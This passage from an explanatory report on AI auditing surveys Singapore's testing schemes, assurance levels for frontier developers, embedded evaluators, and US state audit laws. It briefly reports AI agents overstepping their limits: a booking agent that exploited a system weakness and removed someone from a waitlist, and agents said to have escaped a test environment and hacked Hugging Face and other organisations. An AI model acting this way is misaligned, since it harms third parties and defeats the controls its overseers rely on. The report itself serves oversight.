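The argument is right for managing the bank's own risk. The main practical danger is that the test's writers forget something. *CoverSynth* (2026) examined question sets for five collections of business-style documents and found that they left 31–59% of the groups of related concepts untested. Two of the sets contained only questions answerable from the documents, so they could not test whether a system would say when it did not know. Bank staff might similarly forget to ask about closing a dead relative's account. Sampling real conversations fixes much of this, but only after customers start using the assistant.

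Outsiders are affected more, because they cannot compare the results. Suppose a second bank reports an error rate of 0.05%, apparently half the first bank's limit. Its assistant misquotes fees in 1,000 of its two million conversations a month, and the bank divides its errors by all two million. Only 200,000 of those conversations concern fees. The first bank counts only conversations about fees, and by that method the second bank's error rate is 0.5%, five times the first bank's limit.

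Companies raised the same problem when NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability. BSA, a software trade group, warned that without common standards, audits may use different benchmarks. The accounting firm PwC objected to using the word "audit" without reference to a generally accepted body of standards, because readers otherwise cannot tell how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings provide. Both have a commercial interest in the issue, but the two banks show that the problem is real.

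The banks could compare their results without using identical questions. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues could not use a standard benchmark because each client had its own tools and local way of speaking. The team could still apply the same rules to every client for what counts as an error, which conversations to include and how to choose the sample. Under such rules, each bank would test its assistant against its own fee schedule, just as each pump distributor counts its own stock, and the second bank would have to report 0.5%.

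## Schemes that test systems as well as procedures

Neither of the two banks could prove its error rate to a customer, because each had designed and graded its own test. Several schemes have an outside assessor test the AI system, often along with the company's procedures. Some are for companies that use AI in ordinary products, and others are for the few companies that develop the most capable models, where an auditor needs to see far more than any customer can.

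### Singapore's checks and outside testers

In May 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify, which combines a checklist for a company's procedures with software for testing its AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 on safety, six on fairness and one on explainability. For each check, the company carries out a process and keeps evidence of it. For example, it might write a policy on what to tell consumers about its AI and keep the document as evidence. The company can complete the checklist itself or bring in an external auditor. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001.

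The original AI Verify software measured fairness, explainability and robustness, but could not test generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025. The original software also had "no pass or fail", according to the foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), so the hiring-tool vendor could have used it to learn how differently its tool treated the two groups, but not whether the difference was acceptable.

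By then, IMDA and the foundation had also started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and the application had to be in use or intended for use. The rules did not cover procedures. According to the foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. The applications included a tool for screening job candidates, a road-safety chatbot and an assistant for anti-money-laundering work.

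Each pair had to decide which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to use and how to judge the outputs. The deployers set the priorities. Most were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content.

Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended next steps based on US guidelines. The consulting company SoftServe tested it for accuracy, clinical safety and agreement with the guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) recommends sending low-confidence cases to a person and adding citations to the source text so that reviewers can check a summary more easily.

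Participants found it much harder to decide what to test and how to interpret the results than to run the tests and compute the numbers. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most wrote test data for their particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. They relied mainly on people and AI judges to grade the answers, and AI Verify Foundation recommends calibrating the AI judges against human graders. The foundation also advises testers to check the steps inside an application. At the imaginary bank, this would show whether a wrong fee came from the search tool or the language model.

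The pilot showed that outside firms can test live products, but not that tested products cause less harm than untested ones. Companies willing to let an outside firm test their product are also probably more careful than most. A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation had counted 30 tested applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13.

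IMDA has since turned some of this experience into guidance. Its starter kit for applications built on language models covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. In the kit, IMDA also tries to describe what "good" looks like in a benchmark test, which it did not attempt in the original AI Verify software.

A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), it has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine the outcome, the tools the agent used, the information it saw and whether it respected its permissions. A tester who checked only whether the user got what they asked for could pass an agent that harmed someone else. In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*,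 Chee (2026) describes an agent that someone in Australia asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist.

On the same day, IMDA's chief executive announced the first five accredited testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were also testers in the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as the first starter kit, and reviews its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only particular kinds of testing. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that it does not certify any AI system as safe, and that a test does not cover changes made afterwards.

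### Grading the process and the outcome

The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two kinds of examination more closely. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The questions cover the system from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents.

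The assessor then grades the process and the outcome separately on each topic, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation. The process grade depends on whether the team considered how staff already do the task and how the AI would fit in. The outcome grade depends on whether the AI actually fits in. A team could earn a high process grade and still build something worse than the existing method.

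The final report makes recommendations and gives the whole system one of four grades:

- The assessor did not have enough access to judge it.
- The assessor had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
- The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The first grade resembles an auditor's disclaimer. The others depend on definitions of "baseline" and "best practice" that the researchers drew from earlier literature and their own experience building AI systems. These criteria are useful but not established in the sense of ISAE 3000.

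The assessor is also supposed to return later and check whether the organisation followed the recommendations. This could help the organisation improve, but the assessor would then be judging the results of their own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 avoids that problem by forbidding certification auditors to recommend particular solutions.

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed about it, an end-user, wanted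 concrete information on the system's effects but had no way to get it.

Both findings could help an organisation, and a benchmark would not have revealed either. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents. The pilots therefore provide some evidence that the interviews uncover problems, but almost no evidence that the outcome grades work.

The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views. Most thought it was comprehensive and usable. One repeatedly called it too high-level, another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

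### Insurance as a reason to test

Insurers could give companies a reason to accept outside testing. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), links assurance with insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites AIUC's proposed underwriting standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at AIUC.

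Involving an insurer is attractive because it loses money if it relies on a test that makes a system look better than it is. Suppose an insurer agrees to refund customers whom a bank's AI assistant misinforms about fees, at an average of $15 each. If 0.1% of a million fee conversations a month contain errors, it will pay $180,000 a year, but if the true rate is 0.5%, it will pay $900,000. The insurer therefore has reason to ask whether the bank divided its errors by all conversations or only by those about fees.

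But insurers care mainly about losses that lead to claims. A job applicant whom a biased tool rejects may never find out and so never sue. Very large losses are also rare, so an insurer could underprice them for years before noticing. The best evidence for AIUC-1 would be claims records showing that certified agents cause smaller losses than similar uncertified agents.

### Four levels of assurance for leading developers

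The companies that develop the most capable models are harder to audit because outsiders cannot see most of what might go wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of such a company. Each higher level gives auditors more access, so they have to take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Scope | Time and rough cost |
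|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | One system and the decisions about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Months; $1 million or more |
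| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All the company's activities | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | All activities, including deliberately hidden ones | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

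The authors describe the costs as loose estimates.

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which resembles the negative conclusion of a limited-assurance report. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that it followed its release procedure and check that customers receive the same model the auditor examined. Neither auditor could rule out a secret training run.

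Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1. Most evaluators then had only the same access as ordinary users. Their assessments mostly measured a model's abilities and tendencies at a single point in time, and rarely covered the company's decisions or safety culture. Brundage and colleagues cite a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods.

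AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that barely exist. To confirm that a company has disclosed every major training run, an auditor would have to account for how it used its computing power. If its data centres could do 100 units of work in a month and its records explained only 70, the auditor would ask about the other 30. But reliable accounting is technically difficult, and the company could falsify the records. At AAL-3, the auditor would want cryptographic evidence of how the company trained each model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also inspect the chips for tampering, including by destroying some samples.

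The auditor would also need a way to examine valuable models without making them easier to steal. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides protect their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain.

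The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigates, but not what results the auditor should accept. An AAL-3 auditor might establish beyond serious doubt that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to 1.2 of every 1,000 hazardous requests, but have no accepted rule for deciding whether that is too many. The authors acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if demand for audits grew.

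### Examining the whole company

An auditor could correctly find that a company's public chatbot is safe and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

- The company also runs riskier systems, such as an internal research model with wider permissions than the public product.
- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the auditor has tested it.
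- Parts that are safe separately cause harm together. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still do harm when software links many of its actions into a long task.
- The company protects its public service well but not the model's weights. A thief could run a stolen model without any of the company's safeguards.

Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI software. Chee reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said their agents had also hacked other organisations. Even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have been little use in judging whether its test environment could contain an agent.

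Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance along with its models and systems. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also examine an organisation, but they do not have to attack its models or search its data centres for undisclosed training runs.

An audit that covers AI systems as well as procedures can still examine the systems only superficially. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer. The paper is about auditors who report to a company's own board, but outside auditors would face much the same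 choice. On a tight budget, they might spend most of their time on committees and policies, and produce something close to a management-system certificate.

### Findings that expire

A conventional certificate has an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose instead listing the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version, safety settings and deployment method. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be downgraded or suspended until an auditor had reviewed it.

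Different parts of an audit would run on different schedules. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A company could therefore release a new model before an auditor had finished a four-month examination of the old one.

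Somebody would have to decide which changes cancel an audit finding. If an auditor had approved release 14 of the bank's assistant, a new language model should clearly cancel the finding, but a corrected spelling mistake in the greeting probably should not. For changes in between, the bank would have a reason to call them minor, while an auditor who charges for retests would have a reason to call them major. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review, and compare this unfavourably with materiality in finance.

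Expiry conditions would still be better than a report that gives only the test date. Customers usually cannot see whether a supplier has changed its safety settings. With a public notice that the finding no longer applied, they would know to ask for a new test, even if nobody yet knew whether the system had become less safe.

### The access evaluators have now

Two leading developers have given evaluators much deeper access since Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

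OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator with employee-like access can compare a company's public claims with its internal records, which nobody could do by questioning a chatbot. In that respect, the arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But the level also depends on how long the auditors work, how much they test directly and how independent they are. Neither arrangement amounts to AAL-3, which would require auditors to have authority to examine any system or decision and to be paid by someone other than the company.

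The companies' remaining powers could affect what readers learn. A narrow redaction might remove a security detail that nobody outside needs, but it might also remove the one fact that explains why the evaluators were worried. Even a three-month delay could push a report close to the next major release. These possibilities are not evidence that either company has misused its powers.

METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but if its agreed scope at OpenAI differs from what it examines at Anthropic, favourable reports on the two companies may not be comparable. Other developers do not have to offer similar access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group set up to develop common practices, has proposed baseline terms for agreements between evaluators and developers in a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues cite it to support letting auditors choose their own metrics and methods,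 so that they are not limited to checking the tests a company prefers.

### Whether two assessors would agree

AI Verify Foundation reports that participants in Singapore's pilot suggested moving towards industry standards on what to test and how. Without such standards, two testers could examine the same system and reach different findings. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often two testers agree under any of these schemes. Two of the pilot's applications had two testing firms each, but the pilot did not aim to compare them.

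Firms would have been unlikely to agree if each had made its own choices. Suppose two firms test the bank's fee assistant. One takes 20,000 ordinary conversations, has people grade them and finds 12 errors, or 0.06%. The other writes 300 deliberately difficult questions, uses an AI judge and finds 18 errors, or 6%. Both reports could be accurate, though one error rate is 100 times the other.

IMDA's starter kits should narrow such differences by giving testers a common method. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes a testing standard that builds on this work and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Accreditation should also help by excluding incompetent firms, although competent testers can still choose different questions.

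The Carnegie Mellon framework gives all assessors the same topics and grades, which should make their judgements more consistent, but its wording still leaves them plenty of discretion. For example, on whether a system suits the organisation, the intermediate and industry-leading grades for process both require a team to have considered how the AI will fit in and obtained approval. The main difference is that the intermediate team has "some room for improvement", which a strict assessor could say of almost any team.

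Three of the six experts thought errors could arise from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or uncertainty about what information they would need. One warned that such errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. Two others did not think the process was prone to error. The substantial agreement reported in the paper was between two researchers identifying themes in three interview transcripts, not between assessors grading AI systems.

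Auditors with AAL-2 access or higher should disagree less about facts, because they can look at the same records. Two auditors might both confirm that a company ran its safety tests before a release, yet disagree about whether the tests were good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply predefined criteria, but also to be free to set metrics and decide what counts as success. That freedom makes it harder for a company to steer an audit towards easy questions, but it also makes audits harder to compare. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, metrics and criteria before they see any results, and document their methods so that someone else can repeat them, which would reveal the source of a disagreement but not prevent it.

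A proper study would give two teams the same system and the same access, then compare their findings. It would also have to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose two assessors each judge 50 practices, approve 40 of them and reach the same verdict on 40. They agree 80% of the time, which sounds good. But if each had approved 80% at random, they would still have agreed on

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%

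of the practices. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A score of 0.375 would be a poor basis for deciding which company gets a contract.

Singapore could run such a study with two of its five accredited firms. Each would have to test the same frozen version of an application without seeing the other's work. The firms could choose their own tests in the first round and use identical tests in the second. Comparing the rounds would show how much of their disagreement came from the choice of tests and how much from grading the answers.

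## Who could make an AI audit standard generally accepted

If two of Singapore's accredited firms tested the same application and agreed on every finding, their method would look reliable, but a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Milan would still have no reason to require it. In US accounting, a regulator recognises the rules, companies have to follow them, and auditors who ignore them can lose their livelihood. Parts of such a system now exist for AI, but they are spread across several countries and most are new.

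### The conditions for acceptance

| Condition | US financial auditing | AI auditing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | The SEC recognises FASB's accounting standards and approves the PCAOB's auditing standards | Partial: the EU recognises one standard, on quality management |
| A body that updates the rules | FASB and the PCAOB | Partial: CEN and CENELEC have the job in Europe, but their standards on accuracy and bias are unfinished |
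| Licensed practitioners | States license accountants, and the PCAOB registers their firms | Partial: Singapore has accredited five testing firms, and California will register auditors by 2029 |
| Inspection of auditors | The PCAOB inspects firms that audit public companies | Mostly missing, except for firms that certify management systems |
| Liability | Investors can sue auditors, and the PCAOB can punish them | Largely untested |
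| Users who demand the report | Investors, lenders and the law | Growing: the law requires some audits in the EU and New York City, and will in Illinois from 2028 |

These conditions depend on one another. Someone who sues a careless auditor normally has to show that the work fell below professional standards, which is hard if the profession has not agreed on any. An inspector would have the same difficulty. But lawmakers can create demand for audits before any of the other conditions exist, and Illinois has just done so.

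### An audit duty without a standard

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have done so. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act covers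 incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The Act defines what counts as a catastrophe, but each developer sets its own threshold for deciding that a model might cause one. Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without help, 5% succeed. One developer adds safeguards if a model raises the success rate to 10%, and the other only if it reaches 40%. A model that raised the rate to 20% would trigger safeguards at the first company but not the second, and auditors could find that both had complied.

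The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its definitions do not explain the phrase. In US auditing it usually means the AICPA's rules for auditing accounts, which do not cover risks such as biological weapons. The AICPA's attestation standards, which Brown considers substantively equivalent to ISAE 3000, would fit better, and an auditor could reasonably choose them. Another auditor might treat the methods of an AI testing laboratory as best practice.

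The Act is stronger on access. It entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions, because even an accounting firm with excellent methods can do little without the developer's records. Developers may still require auditors to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who could not keep notes would struggle to show an inspector or a court the evidence for its conclusions.

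The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board. They think accounting firms can hire technical experts but will find it hard to fit that expertise into their assurance methods. AI testing laboratories have the expertise but mostly test models and do not attest to compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers, which they treat as forbidden. But the law bars financial interests between auditor and developer, so an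 unpaid research partnership might be allowed. Both writers founded a company that sells AI assurance.

They also claim every assurance profession develops in the same order, with measurement first, then a profession, then a market that trusts it. One of their examples is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Another is the Chicago Board of Trade, whose standard grades for grain meant buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon.

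Congress required financial audits several years before the McKesson & Robbins fraud led auditors to inspect inventory in person, and about four decades before FASB existed. By requiring AI audits, Illinois could likewise create the demand that pays for better methods. But McKesson's investors had relied on audits done before the methods improved.

### Extending the accountants' standards

Brown proposes keeping ISAE 3000 and writing the missing criteria. This has precedents, since accountants have already extended their methods to environmental claims, cybersecurity and sustainability reports.

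Brown acknowledges a shortage of people who can do the work. Those with the best technical skills often have little training in assurance, and experienced assurance practitioners often have limited technical skills. Several organisations, including Brown's own firm, now offer training or certificates for AI auditors.

Assurance practitioners could extend ISAE 3000 to sustainability partly because companies widely accepted reporting standards written by other organisations, such as the Global Reporting Initiative. This plan has no such standards to rely on. Brown makes a good case that AI needs them, but an auditing standard cannot determine who has the authority to write them. The DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, and auditors still judged the same duty in quite different ways.

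The British government has started with the auditors. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department committed £11 million to an innovation fund and planned a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. By May 2026 it was funding pilots.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also argued in July 2025 for a profession that was "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Its concern about concentration seems justified, given how few firms carried out the first DSA audits.

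A profession could expel dishonest or incompetent auditors, which nobody can do now. But a code of ethics would not help an honest auditor choose between the four-fifths rule and the equal opportunity difference. If a professional body tested its members on a syllabus before anyone had agreed on the audit criteria, it might end up choosing the criteria itself without the public noticing.

### The case for a standing board

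In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards for AI audits can do active harm. Their first reason is that AI systems change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a tool for creating them. An audit standard that suited the original chatbot would soon have been inadequate.

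A model can also become riskier without changing. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, software that linked several copies of a language model so they could carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this beforehand. Similarly, a model that writes code might pose little biological risk until better tools for designing organisms become available.

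A legal minimum could also become a target. If the law required hiring tools to have a ratio of selection rates of at least 0.80, and higher ratios cost more to achieve, a vendor with a ratio of 0.95 might let it slip to 0.82. Whether the rule did more good than harm would depend on vendors' ratios before it took effect.

| Ten imaginary vendors | Average ratio before the rule | Average ratio after the rule |
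|---|---|---|
| Two start at 0.95 and eight at 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Eight start at 0.95 and two at 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

In both rows, the vendors at 0.95 fall to 0.82 and those at 0.70 rise to 0.80. The rule raises the average if most vendors are bad and lowers it if most are good. Even in the second row, applicants who face the two worst tools are better off.

Published tests can also leak into training data. Organisations keep publishing new standards, and nobody has the authority to say which are obsolete.

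This is a serious case against early standardisation. A poor measure could become hard to remove once companies had built software around it, auditors had trained to use it and buyers had written it into contracts. But waiting does not keep poor measures out of use, because each vendor picks its own until there is a common one, and those choices can also become hard to change. The risk also depends on what the standard contains. Requiring every hiring vendor to report both fairness measures, with no pass mark, would lock in much less than a single required score.

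Manheim and colleagues want a standing board to develop and keep revising auditing standards. The board would include both developers and the people AI systems affect. Its auditors would examine how a company develops its models and how seriously its staff take safety. The paper compares the board to bodies such as FASB and the US Food and Drug Administration.

Auditors under such a board would also report problems that the developer had already fixed. Suppose an auditor found that a chatbot gave instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer fixed the problem within a week. The report would still describe the failure, because the fix might work only for the wording the auditor tried and other developers could learn from the failure. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can close a nonconformity once the company has corrected it, and the certificate does not mention that nonconformity.

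The main problem with constant revision is that it makes systems hard to compare. If one system met the 2027 rules and its rival met the stricter 2028 rules, a buyer could not tell which was safer. The board could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report under both sets of rules for a year, though this would add to their costs.

### What California took out of its bill

California came close to creating a board of this kind. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a bill that would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors and review them at least once a year. Its members would have included an AI safety researcher and representatives of businesses, workers and civil society.

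The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other uses of AI. It pointed out that established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. The committee's staff suggested adding working groups of specialists, which would have answered much of the objection.

The governor signed a very different law on 9 September. The table compares the June bill with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

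| | Bill in June | Law in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new standing commission | An existing state agency, advised by working groups |
| What they must write | Minimum and advanced standards for judging AI systems | Criteria for choosing qualified auditors, by 2028 |
| Who proposes the measures | The commission, with outside experts able to submit advanced standards | Each auditor, in its application |
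| What a "covered" audit examines | Whether an AI system complies with state law or meets an advanced standard | Controls, processes or systems set up for an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law |

The last row shows the most important change. In June, the audit was of the AI system itself, but by September it was of the controls around the system, which accounting firms already know how to examine and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors largely cover. The state will still choose auditors partly for their ability to assess the risks an AI system poses, and the working groups may identify useful standards. But the agency does not have to adopt any standard for how a system should behave.

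No company has to hire one of these auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Companies may still have some reason to use it, because a court deciding whether an AI system caused harm can consider an audit, though the audit does not settle the case.

A companion law is stricter about who may audit. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling or carrying out a covered AI audit in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency may investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

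Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. This spares accountants from following overlapping rules, but it also makes entering the market easier for accounting firms than for small technical specialists. The result may not be the plural profession the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted.

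The Chamber of Commerce opposed the register of auditors as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, testified that without clear standards the register "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber also opposed, unless amended, the commission that would have written those standards. The two positions are consistent if established standards organisations can write them instead, but Europe's experience suggests that this would be slow.

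### Independent verification organisations

California's designated auditors are an example of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. Supporters hope that IVOs can update their tests faster than lawmakers can amend a statute, while the government keeps the power to remove bad IVOs. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* is by Fathom, which promotes the idea and sponsored the California bill.

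Virginia considered licensing IVOs before California passed its law. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have created a role for them under the state's information technology agency, but legislators turned it into a study. Fathom (2026) reports that the final version passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and that the governor signed it in April.

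The study law requires Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider what risks AI poses in the state and whether they can be measured. The commission must also review existing standards for reducing those risks, ways to test whether safeguards work, practice in other states and the cost of a scheme, according to the Virginia General Assembly. It must assess licensing and decide which agency could run a framework only if it recommends one.

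The report was due on 1 November 2026. It does not seem to have been published by early December, although the commission may have sent it to the committee chairs named in the law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Kutner (2026) reports in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, who introduced the House version of the study law, also expects the state to regulate AI in 2027.

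The Virginia General Assembly named the state's information technology agency as a candidate to manage licensing, which could be an awkward choice. In October a state watchdog found that the agency was falling short in its oversight of AI, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, according to Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. Without its own guidance, the agency would find it hard to judge another organization's risk guidance.

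The technology trade group TechNet objects that each state will develop different rules. Ohio has its own IVO proposal, and Connecticut has a pilot programme. A developer that sells nationally might need several audits of the same model, each based on a different definition of best practice. Letting states experiment makes some sense while nobody knows which method works best, but they would learn little unless they published comparable results.

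A federal scheme could avoid the duplication. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, write their standards of practice, review their findings and discipline them. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. Although it is only a draft, it covers more of the conditions for acceptance than any state law does. Illinois has prepared for a similar scheme. Developers may comply with its Act by following a designated federal rule if that rule requires equivalent audits.

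### Inspecting the auditors

Licensing tests an auditor's qualifications before the work begins. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors during the work. The best reason for such oversight is that customers cannot see how an audit was done. An inspector could open the file on the bank's fee assistant, regrade 200 of the 20,000 conversations and find out whether the auditor had missed errors or simply copied the bank's figures.

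Complaints are a poor substitute because someone has to suspect misconduct before reporting it. Under California's register, a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know that an auditor counted too few cases. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found.

But inspectors need a standard to inspect against. The PCAOB can fault an auditor for not attending a stock count because AS 2510 ordinarily requires attendance. An AI inspector could check that an auditor was independent, kept proper records and followed the method it had announced, and these checks would be useful from the first day. The inspector could not yet say that 300 test questions were too few, because no rule sets a minimum.

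An AI inspectorate would also be hard to staff and fund. Its inspectors would need the same scarce skills as the auditors, and the companies they oversee could probably pay more. The PCAOB costs far more than the AI auditing industry could support at its present size, and Congress nearly eliminated it, which shows that even an established inspector can lose political support. A new AI inspectorate could start inside an existing agency, but it would then compete with that agency's other work.

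### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors have worked this way for generations, and the arrangement did not prevent the failures at McKesson & Robbins or Enron. The risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's resulting collapse as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations.

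AI auditors may have less reason than financial auditors to fear for their reputation. When a company with false accounts runs out of money, the public usually learns that the audit was wrong. If an audited hiring tool unfairly rejects 500 people, each of them may assume that a better candidate got the job, and the faulty audit may go unnoticed.

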